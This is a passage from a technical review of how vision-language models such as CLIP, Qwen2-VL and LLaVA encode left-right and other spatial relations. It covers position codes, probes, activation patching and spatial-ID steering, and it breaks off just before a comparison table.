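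Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, trained small contrastive models on images made of a single row of ten pixels, with zeros for the background and a number for each object. If object 17 is to the left of object 19, the caption is "17 is on the left of 19". Every pair of objects in the training set appears in both orders, so naming the objects is not enough to match an image to its caption. In the main setup, the training images showed 20 kinds of object on their own but only 15 of them in pairs, and the test used pairs made from the other five.

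The models learned the relation and applied it to the new pairs. Training on more kinds of object helped a great deal, while training on more arrangements of the same objects had little effect.

To find out how this worked, the team reduced the encoder to one layer with four attention heads, parallel copies of the attention mechanism. The image vector then comes entirely from a class token, an extra token that gathers information from the pixels. In one head, the class token attended mostly to the object on the right, whatever that object was. In the other three, it attended more to the object on the left. Because each head has its own weights, the image vector can record which object was on which side.

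The preference for a side comes from the position embeddings. Each pixel's input vector is e + p, where the token embedding e depends on the object and p is the position embedding. Suppose that X is at position a, on the left, and Y is at position b. If q is the class token's query and K the matrix that produces keys, the attention scores before normalisation differ by

S(X) − S(Y) = q · K(e_X − e_Y) + q · K(p_a − p_b) = T + Π

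Swapping the two objects reverses the sign of T, which depends on what they are, but leaves Π as it was. The lead of the left-hand object is now −T + Π. For the head to favour the same side both times, the two leads must have the same sign:

(T + Π)(−T + Π) = Π² − T² > 0, so |Π| > |T|

The attention head must weight position more heavily than object identity. In the trained model, the interaction between the query's token embedding and the keys' position embeddings produced a steady slope in attention from one end of the row to the other. A model trained on too few kinds of object had no such slope and failed on new pairs.

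Yamamoto and colleagues then set this interaction to zero in the trained model. Accuracy on new pairs fell to nearly 50%, although the model could still identify which two objects were present. Removing every position term from both the attention scores and the values that attention passes on lowered accuracy to 50%. Most of the model's ability to tell left from right therefore depends on the slope.

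The same slope appeared in models trained on images of four by four pixels. A rotary position code also worked without learned position embeddings, but by a different mechanism. When the captions used both "left of" and "right of", the models succeeded only after the team added a second layer to the text encoder. The experiments used tiny worlds with a few dozen objects at most, but they show that training with a cosine score can teach direction when the data require it.

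### How a symmetric score cancels direction

Li, Du and colleagues kept CLIP's encoder frozen and compared captions with its patch vectors instead of its image vector, to find out which kinds of score could recover direction.

The simplest kind of word-to-patch matching compares each word with each image patch and adds up the similarities. If the text encoder processes each word separately, word order doesn't affect the total, so "cup left of plate" and "plate left of cup" get exactly the same score.

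A more elaborate score also compares relations. Let A be a table of relations between patches, such as the distance from each patch to every other, and B a table of relations between words. The similarities between words and patches indicate which patches belong to the cup and which to the plate. Averaging A over those patches gives M(cup, plate), the relation from the cup's region to the plate's, and M(plate, cup), the relation in the opposite direction. Leaving out terms that relate a word to itself, the score is

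M(cup, plate) B(plate, cup) + M(plate, cup) B(cup, plate)

Reversing the relation in the caption exchanges the two entries of B. The score before the reversal minus the score after it is

[M(cup, plate) − M(plate, cup)] × [B(plate, cup) − B(cup, plate)]

The distance from the cup to the plate equals the distance from the plate to the cup, so the first bracket is zero and the score can't distinguish the two captions, however good the encoder is. The similarity between two patch vectors doesn't depend on their order either, so it has the same limitation.

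Signed displacement does depend on order: if the cup is three columns to the left of the plate, the plate is three columns to the right of the cup. With displacement in A, the score becomes a positive number times

D = e · (c_cup − c_plate)

where c is the average position of the patches that match a word, weighted by how well they match, and e points in the direction that the caption names. For "cup left of plate", D is positive when the cup is farther left. The table shows how well this readout did without any training, for CLIP and for SigLIP2, a newer contrastive model. VSR consists of true or false statements about photographs.

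| Test | Chance | CLIP, own score | CLIP, displacement | SigLIP2, own score | SigLIP2, displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VG-Relation, left or right | 50% | 49.64% | 90.45% | 49.95% | 92.09% |
| COCO-spatial | 50% | 45.30% | 92.33% | 49.01% | 96.53% |
| What'sUp, with front and behind | 50% | 53.67% | 93.22% | 51.69% | 100% |
| What'sUp, with on and under | 25% | 26.96% | 31.62% | 29.17% | 74.26% |
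| VSR, horizontal relations | 50% | 53.87% | 73.86% | 54.70% | 76.10% |

When the experimenters paired the captions with unrelated photographs, the displacement readout fell to about chance, so it depends on the image. Its main weakness is locating the objects. In the What'sUp photographs with "on" and "under", the positions it found contradicted the true relation in 147 of 412 cases with CLIP and 36 with SigLIP2. Some VSR errors come from viewpoint instead. The readout matched 92.9% of the true statements made from the viewer's perspective, but only 22.4% of those made from an object's perspective.

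Li, Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs of cancellation do not cover CLIP's usual score. CLIP's text encoder processes the words in order, and its scores for swapped captions never tied. Experiments show that CLIP's score misses direction, but the algebra does not explain why.

The recovery shows that the patch vectors and their layout together contain enough to determine the direction, but not that any one vector encodes left or right. The displacement readout takes each patch's coordinates from the known grid layout, and a parsing rule supplies the rest, including which object is the subject and which way "left" points. CLIP only has to provide patch vectors that look more like a cup where the cup is, which an encoder with no position code could do in principle.

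Another test suggests that the final image embedding contains little position information. In *Blind to Position, Biased in Language*, An, Kang and colleagues (2025) cut images into tiles, shuffled them and ran contrastive encoders on both versions. They then compared each patch's vector before and after shuffling. The vectors in the middle layers changed with the arrangement, but the final embedding hardly changed.

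### What the caption vector retains

Contrastive models could also lose spatial information on the text side. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, tested this with CASP-VL, a set of edited captions. They wrote up to five simple sentences about each annotated scene. Without changing the image, they then replaced one relation with another, such as "on" with "beneath", or changed the colour of one object. This gave 1,491 relation edits covering 16 relations and 2,400 colour edits covering 12 colours.

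Their metric, EICS, uses a linear probe. They trained the probe to identify the relation or colour from the caption vector, using original captions only, and then tested it on edited captions from other images:

EICS = (share of edited captions for which the probe gives the new label) − (1 / number of labels)

With 16 relations, chance is 0.0625. If the probe gives the new relation for 13.25% of the edited captions, EICS is 0.07. A perfect probe would score about 0.938. For comparison, Garg and Shani trained the same kind of probe on a bag of words, which counts each word and ignores order. The results are for CLIP's last text layer.

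| Input to the probe | EICS, colour | EICS, relation |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled caption vector (end-of-text token) | 0.312 | 0.070 |
| Average over all tokens | 0.309 | 0.093 |
| Activation of the edited word | 0.917 | 0.930 |
| Bag of words | 0.332 | 0.372 |

The edited word's own activation identifies the relation almost perfectly, but the pooled vector retains less than a fifth of what the word counts provide. For colour, the pooled vector does nearly as well as the word counts.

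Saying that this information is "destroyed" overstates the loss, partly because EICS mainly tests whether the probe can recover which relation word occurred. A bag of words is the same for "cup left of plate" and "plate left of cup", yet it gets a much higher EICS than CLIP's caption vector, so a high score would not show that the vector encodes which object is on the left. The 0.930 at the relation word has the same limitation, since colour words score as well at their own tokens.

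The loss is also smaller with shorter captions. With five sentences, the probe has to pick out the edited relation without any indication of which sentence contains it. When Garg and Shani kept only the edited sentence, EICS for relations rose to 0.487 for the pooled vector and 0.702 for the average over tokens, compared with 0.938 for the bag of words. Even then, the pooled vector retained only about half of the relation signal, compared with 98% of the colour signal. On the five-sentence captions, a nonlinear probe barely improved on the linear one, so the missing information probably isn't just encoded nonlinearly.

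In a separate, direct test of word order, the researchers swapped the two objects in 1,280 single-sentence captions and trained a probe to distinguish the originals from the swapped versions. The probe was right 57.4% of the time, whereas a bag-of-words representation would give chance accuracy. Some of the difference may come from plausibility, because "cup on table" is more common than "table on cup". The caption vector therefore holds at most weak information about which object has which role in the relation.

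Garg and Shani also compared the captions with the unchanged photographs. After a relation edit, CLIP scored the wrong caption higher in 66% of cases, although the average difference was only 0.0014. After a colour edit, it scored the correct caption higher in 61.6% of cases. Some relation words may raise the score whatever the image shows, so the 66% figure isn't enough to conclude that CLIP gets spatial relations backwards. Li, Du and colleagues controlled for this in a test of vertical relations by also using unrelated photographs. SigLIP2 chose the correct caption 27.1% of the time with unrelated photographs and 43.1% with the right ones, so the right image helped by 16 points, though accuracy stayed below chance. Garg and Shani report no such control.

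Their test of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a generative VLM, adds little evidence about spatial understanding. They gave the model each caption with a blank grey image and probed the last token of the prompt. EICS was 0.115 for relations and 0.143 for colours, too close to establish a difference. The relation word's own activation still scored at least 0.86. CLIP's score has to come from one summary of the caption, but when LLaVA answers, later tokens can draw on the relation word directly, so a low score at the last token doesn't mean that LLaVA has lost the relation. The test also can't show how the model represents a scene, because the image was blank.

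### Whether one space can hold everything

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that the problem lies in the geometry of CLIP's embedding space, where images and captions are points on the same unit sphere and are compared only by the angle between them. They conclude from a formal analysis that this geometry prevents CLIP from correctly representing what an image contains, which attribute belongs to which object, where things are, and negation. If they are right, better training data can't make one such space represent all four correctly.

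This argument doesn't apply to every contrastive model. The small models of Yamamoto and colleagues also compare one image vector with one caption vector by cosine, and they learned left and right well enough to handle new pairs. But their scenes had no attributes or negation, so these results don't refute the claim about a space that has to represent everything.

Fine-tuning results fit the geometric argument but are weak evidence for it. Li, Du and colleagues tested three versions of CLIP that other teams had fine-tuned to handle the composition of captions better. With the usual scoring, these models still got between 48.8% and 51.3% on the left–right pairs, while the displacement readout reached 88.6% to 90.2% on the same encoders. Other training methods might do better.

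Kang, Song and colleagues propose keeping the full map of similarities between patches and words and training a small model to score it. Like the displacement readout, this avoids compressing the image into one vector before the comparison. Generative VLMs also avoid this compression because their language models receive many image tokens. CLIP's score was right on 49.6% of the VG-Relation pairs. On the same pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses a CLIP encoder, chose correctly 65.7% of the time when it answered in text, and Qwen3-VL-8B 87.9%.

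## How the order of objects spreads across image tokens

The encoder's position code influences every image token before the language model receives them. To answer a question about several objects, the language model must still determine which tokens belong to which object and where each object is relative to the others.

### Finding an object by its place

In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) gave Qwen2-VL-7B pictures of coloured shapes, each with an unfinished caption that named every object except one. For a picture with a red square, a blue circle and a green triangle, the caption might stop after "a red square, a blue circle and a", and the model had to name the triangle.

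At the last token of the prompt, the activations in layers 19 and 20 clustered by the missing object's location in the picture, whatever the object was. In layers 23 to 27, they clustered by its colour and shape. The model therefore seems to compute the missing object's location first and then use it to retrieve the object's colour and shape. Assouel and colleagues call the location signal a position ID. The position ID for "top left", for example, works like a symbol that can stand for any object there.

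*Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of the study, covers seven models and identifies three groups of attention heads. In Qwen2-VL, heads in layers 12 to 16 retrieve the position IDs of objects that the caption has already named. Heads in layers 18 and 19 select the ID of the missing object, and heads in layers 20 to 27 use that ID to retrieve its colour and shape from the image tokens.

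The team then edited the IDs in computer-rendered scenes of two animals. They averaged the heads' outputs over many pictures, separately for the left and the right animal, then subtracted one average and added the other. For every model and every group of heads, the edit made the model give the other animal's colour in more than 79% of cases. That figure comes from the edit strength and number of heads that worked best, so it is an upper estimate.

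Weak position IDs also help explain some errors. Qwen2-VL-7B named the missing object in 79% of four-by-four grids when the objects differed clearly, but in only 59% when many shared a colour or a shape. Its position IDs were weaker in these harder grids. When Assouel and colleagues replaced the last token's activation in layer 18 with the average for the same place in the easier grids, accuracy rose to 70%.

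### Three squares in a row

Position IDs could come from the vision encoder, or the language model could construct them. Cui, Prakash and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities, mostly using pictures of three objects in a row or column. They looked for what they call ordering information, a representation of an object's place in the row or column that doesn't depend on what the object is.

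Suppose the first picture shows a red, a green and a blue square from left to right, and the prompt is "The color of the square to the left of the green square is". The answer is red. The second picture shows a brown, a grey and a black square, and the prompt is about the square to the right of the grey one, so the answer is black. The experimenters copied the last token's activation from the second run into the first, one layer at a time.

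| Layer patched in Qwen2-VL-7B | Answer in the first run | What the patch transferred |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 19 | red | nothing that changes the answer |
| 20 to 22 | blue | the place, third in the row |
| 23 to 27 | black | the colour |

The model answers blue, which is wrong for both questions, because the patch carries the place from the second picture and the model then looks up the colour at that place in the first. All five models went through the same three phases. The middle phase fell at layers 18 to 21 of 28 in Qwen2-VL-2B and layers 22 to 25 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B.

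This test alone can't distinguish "third in the row" from "right of the reference object", because the reference is always the middle square and the patch could be carrying the direction from the second question. However, the captions used by Assouel and colleagues contain no direction words, and their models also identified a position before retrieving the features.

### Strips of background

Cui, Prakash and colleagues tested whether image tokens carry ordering information before they reach the language model. They took the tokens produced by the vision encoder and its connecting network, kept only those that belonged to objects, and trained linear probes to classify them as left, middle or right. The probes classified tokens from new pictures almost perfectly.

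The experimenters then applied the same probes to the background. The probes gave empty tokens above and below each square the same label as that square, such as "left" for the left square, so the predictions formed vertical strips. The strips were horizontal when the objects were in a column and diagonal when the objects were on a diagonal.

The strips appear at different depths in different encoders. Gemma-3-4b's encoder uses learned absolute embeddings, and the strips are present from the input. A probe at the input gave the correct label an average probability of 0.90 on background tokens in the object's column and 0.20 elsewhere. Qwen2-VL-7B's encoder has only a rotary code, so a probe at its input did no better than chance. Its strips formed over the first five to ten layers. The strips may be a by-product of the position code, which would fit the experiments that mirrored that code.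 Kang and colleagues likewise found that position codes linearly explain the spatial IDs on object words.

A strip could then reflect only the column the patches share, not any order the encoder encodes among the objects. To check, Cui, Prakash and colleagues drew the row of squares in two versions, one shifted left and one shifted right, so that the last square of one was in the same spot as the first square of the other. A probe that used only the location of each patch would give that spot the same label both times, so it could label at most five of the six squares across the two versions correctly, or 83%.

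A single probe trained on both versions of the row scored 80.8% at the input of Gemma's encoder, about what location alone allows, and 99.3% by layer 10. In Qwen2-VL-7B, such a probe reached 99.9% by layer 10. The encoders therefore represent an object's position in the order as well as its location in the image. A probe trained on one version and tested on the other got at most 10% correct in Gemma and at most 60% in Qwen, so both kinds of information are present together.

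### Patching squares and patching strips

To test whether the strips affect the answer, the experimenters used a second picture with the red and blue squares swapped. They replaced the tokens around the red square on the left of the first picture with those around the red square on the right of the second, and did the same for the blue squares. Each location kept its colour, but its tokens now came from the opposite side.

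Replacing only the tokens of the squares did not reliably change the answer. Replacing the tokens of both the squares and their strips changed it from red to blue in Qwen2-VL-7B. This worked at the input of the language model and in its layers up to about the 23rd, by which point the last token has received the information needed to answer.

In Qwen2-VL-7B, each strip is four tokens wide on a 12 by 12 grid, so the two full-height strips cover 96 of the 144 image tokens, while the two squares cover eight. Patching the strips might work partly because it leaves little of the original layout in place. In Gemma-3-4b, though, two strips cover only three eighths of the image, and patching them still reversed left and right. However, patching the encoder's output in Gemma did not reverse the order of objects in a column.

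Two other models deviate from the pattern. In Qwen3-VL-8B, patching the tokens changed the answer only at layer 1 or later, not at the input, which fits the direct route from its encoder to those first layers. In Pixtral-12B, patching strips changed the answer only in layers 8 to 17, so its language model seems to construct the order with little help from the encoder. Pixtral's accuracy on the synthetic pictures was also only 55 to 63%, while the other four models scored 96% or more.

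Assouel and colleagues concluded instead that position IDs are located in the patches of each object. They asked models for the colour of a named shape and edited only the keys of the image tokens on two objects, swapping the average key for one position with the average key for the other. The models then often gave the other object's colour.

The two results can both be right, because the experiments changed different things. Assouel and colleagues shifted the keys, which direct attention, by twice the measured difference in the layers where the model retrieves a colour. Cui, Prakash and colleagues asked about a relation and replaced whole activations. When they replaced only the squares' activations, the background still carried the original layout. Editing an object's own tokens may be enough to redirect the colour lookup but not to override the layout information in the rest of the image.

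Evidence beyond spatial questions also suggests that influential tokens needn't lie on the relevant object. In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) corrupted an image, restored the clean activation of a single token in the vision encoder, and measured how much of the lost score returned. This recovery had little correlation with how much the token's patch overlapped a box around the object mentioned in the text. The correlation was 0.062 over 100 samples in CLIP, and the average correlations in six generative VLMs were between about −0.02 and 0.09.

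Kumar S and colleagues measure overlap by dividing the area that the patch and the box share by the area they cover together, which makes these correlations hard to interpret. A patch lying wholly inside a box the size of 20 patches scores only 0.05. One influential token that they present as barely overlapping its target scored 0.049, so it may have been entirely on the target. Other influential tokens had no overlap at all, which is better evidence for their claim. The study is preliminary and doesn't test whether the tokens carry the order of objects.

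### An order rebuilt by the language model

Cui, Prakash and colleagues next removed the encoder's ordering information to test whether the language model depended on it. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour shown alone in the middle of a picture, and the background tokens with those from an empty picture. The language model still received the tokens in the usual sequence with the usual position ids, but the tokens' contents no longer indicated where each square was.

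The table gives accuracy before and after this edit on three sets of pictures: squares, assorted shapes and everyday objects. Chance accuracy is 33%.

| Model | Squares | Shapes | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100% → 60% | 100% → 62% | 100% → 43% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100% → 62% | 100% → 51% | 96% → 19% |
| Gemma-3-4b | 98% → 57% | 99% → 64% | 99% → 54% |
| Pixtral-12B | 55% → 41% | 55% → 78% | 63% → 42% |

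Most scores fell sharply but stayed above chance. Qwen2-VL-2B dropped below chance on everyday objects, so not every model can compensate on every task. Pixtral improved on shapes, perhaps because it makes little use of the encoder's information about object order.

With the encoder's order removed, patching only the squares' tokens did change the answer. In Qwen2-VL-7B, this worked in layers 11 to 20, so by then the language model had attached a place in the row to each square. This rebuilt order was almost purely relative. When the experimenters shifted the rows so that absolute location and order pointed to different answers, the model's answers followed the order. When they patched the encoder's strips in the same test, the model gave substantial probability to both answers.

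Some of these tests had few usable picture pairs, because the weakened model had to get both pictures right first. The experiment also shows only that the language model can build an order when the encoder supplies none. With intact images, the language model seems to contribute little, which fits the earlier finding that mirroring its position ids barely changes left–right answers.

### Token order and the length of image tokens

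In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a reason why the language model makes so little use of its own position signals. They first shuffled LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens at random before the language model received them. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 58.6% on GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, and only from 56.6% to 56.3% on the 2D half of CV-Bench.

They concluded that VLMs treat an image as a bag of tokens. But the same result would follow if the encoder has already marked each token with its position, because the language model can then recover the layout from shuffled tokens. The CV-Bench score was also low to begin with, so the model had little spatial ability to lose. When they averaged all 576 image tokens into one and retrained the model, its scores fell by at most 8.5 points on the three benchmarks they tried, which suggests that many of those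 questions don't require a detailed layout.

Their explanation rests on the norm, or length, of the vectors. Image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 had norms between about 10 and 1,000, compared with 0.3 to 1 for text tokens. The attention score between a query q and a key k is

|q| |k| cos φ / √d

where d is the number of components and φ is the angle between the vectors, which the rotary code changes. Qi and colleagues argue that very long image tokens would dominate attention, so the model learns during training to scale their scores down. Position acts through those same scores and therefore loses influence as well.

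This argument omits a step in which LLaVA-1.5's language model rescales every activation to a standard size before computing queries and keys. A long image token therefore doesn't automatically produce a long key. Length could still matter because each layer adds its result to the activation, and a small addition hardly changes the direction of a very long vector. This could make it difficult for the language model to encode the order of objects in the image tokens.

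To test their idea, Qi and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 with image token vectors scaled to the length of text token vectors. Accuracy rose from 56.6% to 59.9% on the 2D half of CV-Bench and from 56.6% to 59.3% on synthetic spatial questions, but fell slightly on questions about the relative position of shapes. Adding features from the middle layers of the vision encoder raised the synthetic score further, to 64.8%, a larger gain than scaling had produced, but lowered the CV-Bench score to 58.7%.

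*Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch*, another study of LLaVA, instead blames the CLIP-style encoder and the flattening of the image into a one-dimensional sequence.

### Adding ordering vectors to photographs

If VLMs depend on the encoder's ordering information, strengthening it might correct their mistakes. Cui, Prakash and colleagues tried this on photographs from COCO-spatial. They took the directions that their position probes had learned and added them to every image token:

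new token = token + α × probe direction

with a strength α between 1 and 15. Although they call this amplification, the formula adds the same vector to tokens on the left and on the right. It doesn't directly widen the difference between them, so how it repairs an answer remains unclear.

They asked each question twice, with the two options in opposite orders, and counted it as correct only if both answers were right. The table shows accuracy on 440 items for the two models with enough errors to study.

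| Edit | Qwen2-VL-2B | Gemma-3-4b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 53% |
| Random direction, best strength for each item | 65% | 57% |
| Probe direction, best strength for each item | 82% | 72% |
| Probe direction, one strength for all items | 77% | 65% |
| Probe direction, strength 6, all items tested again | 70.9% | 53.6% |

The gains of 22 and 19 points in the third row come from trying a range of strengths on each failed item and keeping whichever worked. This requires knowing the correct answers, so 82% and 72% are upper limits. Random directions given the same search gained only 4 or 5 points, so the probe directions do have a specific effect.

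All rows except the last also assume that the edit doesn't change correct answers. When the experimenters retested every item at strength 6, Qwen2-VL-2B kept about half of its best-case gain. In Gemma-3-4b, the edit corrected about 47 wrong answers but made about 43 correct answers wrong. Asking Qwen2-VL-2B to reason step by step raised its accuracy more than the edit did, to 75.2%, although it also made a larger share of previously correct answers wrong. The same prompt lowered Gemma's accuracy to 46.4%.

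In a stricter version, the experimenters chose the strength on about 70% of the failures and measured repairs on the rest. Qwen2-VL-2B's probe directions repaired 10 of 31 horizontal failures and 8 of 21 vertical ones, compared with 5 and 4 for random directions. Gemma's probe directions repaired 9 of 41 horizontal failures and random directions repaired 7, which is no clear difference. The difference was much clearer on composite pictures made from What'sUp photographs, where Gemma's probe directions repaired 78 of 134 failures and random directions repaired 17.

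The method also worked on other relations in the original What'sUp photographs. With the same intervention strength for all failures, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy rose from 72.7% to 91.3% on "on" and "under" and from 73.0% to 93.6% on "in front of" and "behind". Random directions raised accuracy to 76.4% and 80.4%, respectively. These scores again assume that the intervention doesn't make any correct answer wrong. Gemma improved from 65.8% to 83.9% on "on" and "under", but 53 of its 55 failures were photographs of one object on another, so generally pushing answers towards "on" would have looked just as successful.

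Probe directions transfer between datasets. Directions learned from What'sUp repaired 48.1% of Qwen2-VL-2B's horizontal failures on COCO-spatial, compared with 47.2% for directions learned from COCO-spatial itself. Directions also transfer between axes. A probe trained on left and right repaired 33.3% of the vertical failures, nearly as many as the 35.2% for a probe trained on above and below, while random directions repaired 1.9%.

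Cui, Prakash and colleagues suggest that the two axes share a code for "first" and "second". However, the horizontal probe classified only 60% of the vertical object tokens correctly, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Alternatively, the added vector may make the model more consistent in general. An item counts as a failure if the model is wrong under either order of the options, so an edit that made the model less sensitive to that order would repair failures on both axes without supplying any spatial information.

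## Location vectors attached to object words

Image tokens can carry the layout of a scene, but the cup and the plate appear as words in the question, so a VLM has to connect those words with the layout. Kang and colleagues propose that it does so by adding a spatial ID to the activation of each object word. The model can then use these activations alone to answer the question in later layers. Cui, Prakash and colleagues instead emphasise the image tokens, including those in the background.

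### Swapping activations with the mirror image

Kang and colleagues first looked for the layers in which each group of tokens matters. They asked a left–right question about a COCO-spatial photograph and patched in activations from its mirror image, one layer at a time. They patched the activations of all the image tokens, all the text tokens, or only the object words. When a model split a word into pieces, such as "therm" and "ometer", they patched only the last piece.

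They measured the result as a belief shift, a ratio from 0 (no change) to 1 (the same probability as for the mirror image).

| Activations swapped | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All image tokens | strong effect | effect fades | little effect |
| Object words only | little effect | effect in a narrow band | little effect |
| All text tokens | little effect | effect grows | strong effect |

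The strong effects at both ends follow from the architecture. Swapping all the image tokens at the input is equivalent to showing the model the mirror image, and swapping all the text tokens after the last layer replaces the activation that produces the answer. The useful findings are the point where influence passes from image to text, which Kang and colleagues call the "modality merging point" in their slides, and the narrow band of layers in which the object words matter. The object words presumably haven't received the location before this band, and other text tokens have probably already used it by the end, so changing the object words after that has little effect on the answer.

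Swapping the same number of other words, chosen at random, had only a small effect. In one synthetic example, swapping the object words together with their neighbouring tokens worked slightly better than swapping them alone, so some of the information spreads to nearby tokens.

Kang and colleagues also used pairs of pictures in which two objects stayed in place but exchanged colours. When they asked the model about the colours, swapping the activation of the word "backpack" had no effect, but swapping the activations of the colour words in the middle layers changed the answer. Over 100 such images, the colour words again had much more influence than other words. They conclude that each colour word holds the location of its colour, which the model matches to the location held in the object word. The experiment doesn't rule out that the colour word instead holds the identity of the object with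 that colour.

### Deriving a spatial ID

An object word's activation encodes what the object is as well as where it is. To isolate the location, Kang and colleagues used synthetic pictures and averaged out the rest:

1. Place object o in row r and column c of a 4-by-4 grid, over a random natural background, and ask a question that names it.
2. At a chosen layer, record the activation of the object's word, hₒ(r, c).
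3. Subtract the object's mean over all 16 positions: Δₒ(r, c) = hₒ(r, c) − mean(hₒ).
4. Average the result over N objects: Δ(r, c) = (1/N) Σ Δₒ(r, c).

Step 3 removes whatever doesn't depend on the object's position, such as the meaning of "cup". Step 4 reduces the influence of particular objects and backgrounds. The result, Δ(r, c), is the spatial ID for that position.

The horizontal direction is the average of Δ(r, c₂) − Δ(r, c₁) over all rows and all pairs of columns with c₂ to the right of c₁. A 4-by-4 grid has four rows and six pairs of columns, which gives 24 differences to average. Exchanging rows and columns in this calculation gives the vertical direction.

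Here is an invented case with two objects, two positions and activations of only two numbers:

| Word | Activation, left | Activation, right | Mean | ID, left | ID, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cup" | (4, 1) | (6, 3) | (5, 2) | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| "plate" | (1, 6) | (3, 6) | (2, 6) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Average | | | | (−1, −0.5) | (1, 0.5) |

The horizontal direction is (1, 0.5) − (−1, −0.5) = (2, 1). Adding it to the activation of "cup" when the cup is on the left gives (6, 2), close to the word's activation of (6, 3) when the cup is on the right. The remaining difference arises because the activation for "cup" doesn't change in exactly the same way as the one for "plate".

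Sixteen positions make a more demanding test than two, because subtracting the mean from two IDs always makes them opposites, while 16 IDs could fall in any arrangement. Kang and colleagues used 86,400 images of 90 object pairs in four sizes, with objects from Objaverse, a public collection of 3D models. When they projected the IDs from the middle layers onto the horizontal and vertical directions, the 16 points formed an approximate 4-by-4 grid. The method itself produces some of this order, since the directions come from the same IDs, but it doesn't guarantee a regular grid.

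The activation of the word "left" also lay closer to the IDs from the left of the grid, and "right" closer to those from the right. The IDs were similar when the prompt asked only whether the objects were in the image, so the models attach location to object words even when the question isn't about location. In Qwen and LLaVA models, the grid persisted for objects between 80 and 176 pixels wide, and the two directions explained at least about half of the variance. In some of the 11 models, however, the horizontal and vertical directions were strongly correlated, which suggests that those models do not fully separate the two axes.

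### Copying the position code through attention

Why would many differently trained models develop such vectors? Kang and colleagues derive an answer from the way attention works. They write the image token at position p as

xₚ = sₚ + Pψ(p) + εₚ

where sₚ is the content, ψ(p) is the position code, the matrix P converts that code into the form the language model uses, and εₚ is a small remainder. An attention head adds to the object word a weighted sum of the image tokens, transformed by the head's value and output matrices, W_V and W_out. If nearly all the attention from "cup" goes to one patch of the cup at p, the head adds approximately

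W_out W_V [sₚ + Pψ(p)]

Now move the cup around the grid and subtract the mean over all positions. The content term stays the same and cancels out, leaving

Δ(p) ≈ M[ψ(p) − mean(ψ)], with M = W_out W_V P

The spatial ID is therefore a linear function of the position code. The matrix M doesn't depend on the object, which explains why one set of IDs could work for many objects. If a later layer's weights for "left" and "right" differ along the horizontal part of Δ, the ID raises the score of one word and lowers that of the other. The ID describes only one object's location, so a model still needs a way to compare two objects.

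To test the prediction, Kang and colleagues fitted a linear map from position codes to spatial IDs. They limited the map's rank (the number of independent components of the code it can use) to two or three. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the IDs that each fit explains.

| Model | Rank 2 | Rank 3 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.458 | 0.854 |
| LLaMA-3.2-Vision-11B | 0.610 | 0.869 |
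| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.605 | 0.903 |

A good fit takes three components, although an image has only two axes. Kang and colleagues suggest that the third encodes distance from the centre. The fit is weak evidence that attention copied the position code, because a 4-by-4 grid provides only 16 IDs and the reported R² measures the fit to those same IDs, not to new ones. Position codes also change smoothly across the image, so they could fit any smoothly changing location signal, whatever its origin. Kang and colleagues call their derivation "highly minimal" and expect the real computation to be noisier and partly nonlinear. They also found similar vectors for time in video models that have no explicit time code.

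The assumption that attention goes to the object's own patch has a further problem. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the image tokens covering one object with an average image token. They used 614 photographs from What'sUp and asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B both to draw a box around the object and to choose the relation between two objects from four options.

| Tokens replaced | Box around target correct | Relation correct | Relation correct, same number of random tokens replaced |
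|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 96.1% | |
| Target object | 19.6% | 94.8% | 95.4% |
| Target object and a border one token wide | 2.6% | 89.7% | 94.5% |

The model can hardly draw the box without the object's own tokens, but it still gets the relation right, so it must be getting a rough location from somewhere else. The surrounding tokens are one possible source, since background tokens also carry position and the encoder's attention can spread information about the object to them. Attention could then still copy a position code, but from these tokens instead of the object's own.

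Simpler explanations are also possible. Liu and colleagues replaced one object at a time, so the model may infer the relation from the position of the remaining object. The replacement also leaves a block of identical tokens where the object was, which could itself indicate its location. They ran the same test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, but it got only 24.8% of the relations right before any edit, which is about chance, so its stable score is not evidence about the mechanism.

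### Steering with spatial IDs

If the model uses the spatial ID on a word, changing the ID should change the answer. Kang and colleagues tested this on 100 COCO photographs by adding the ID for a chosen position to the word for one object and subtracting the ID for the mirrored position. The model became more likely to answer "right" when the added ID came from the right of the grid and "left" when it came from the left, whichever answer was originally correct.

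Questions about distance help to rule out the possibility that an edit like this simply promotes the word "right" without changing where the model represents the object. Moving an object's ID to the right made "far" more likely and "near" less likely when the reference object was on the left, and had the opposite effect when the reference object was on the right. Moving an object's ID to a place between two others also made the model more likely to say the object was between them. In LLaVA, changing only the horizontal position didn't affect answers about "above" and "below", and changing only the vertical position didn't affect answers about "left" and "right".

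The larger test used all of COCO-spatial and 11 models with up to 14 billion weights. For each question, Kang and colleagues chose the IDs most likely to reverse the answer. These IDs reversed a median of about 64% of the answers, compared with 29.5% for noise vectors. (They give 64.6% in the text and 64.4% in a figure caption.)

The noise rate shows how disruptive the edits are. With two options, an edit that made every answer random would reverse half of them, so a noise rate of 29.5% is what we would see if noise made 59% of the answers random. Disruption alone could hardly explain a reversal rate of 64%, which is well above half. For a model with a rate below 50%, the comparison with noise is needed to show any specific effect.

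The choice of layers also favours the spatial IDs. Kang and colleagues steered the middle third of the layers, picked the three layers where the IDs had the greatest effect, and reported the noise results for the same three.

In a separate comparison on four models, they extracted IDs from the object words and from the words "left" and "right", then added each kind of ID to both kinds of word. The table shows how often the answers reversed.

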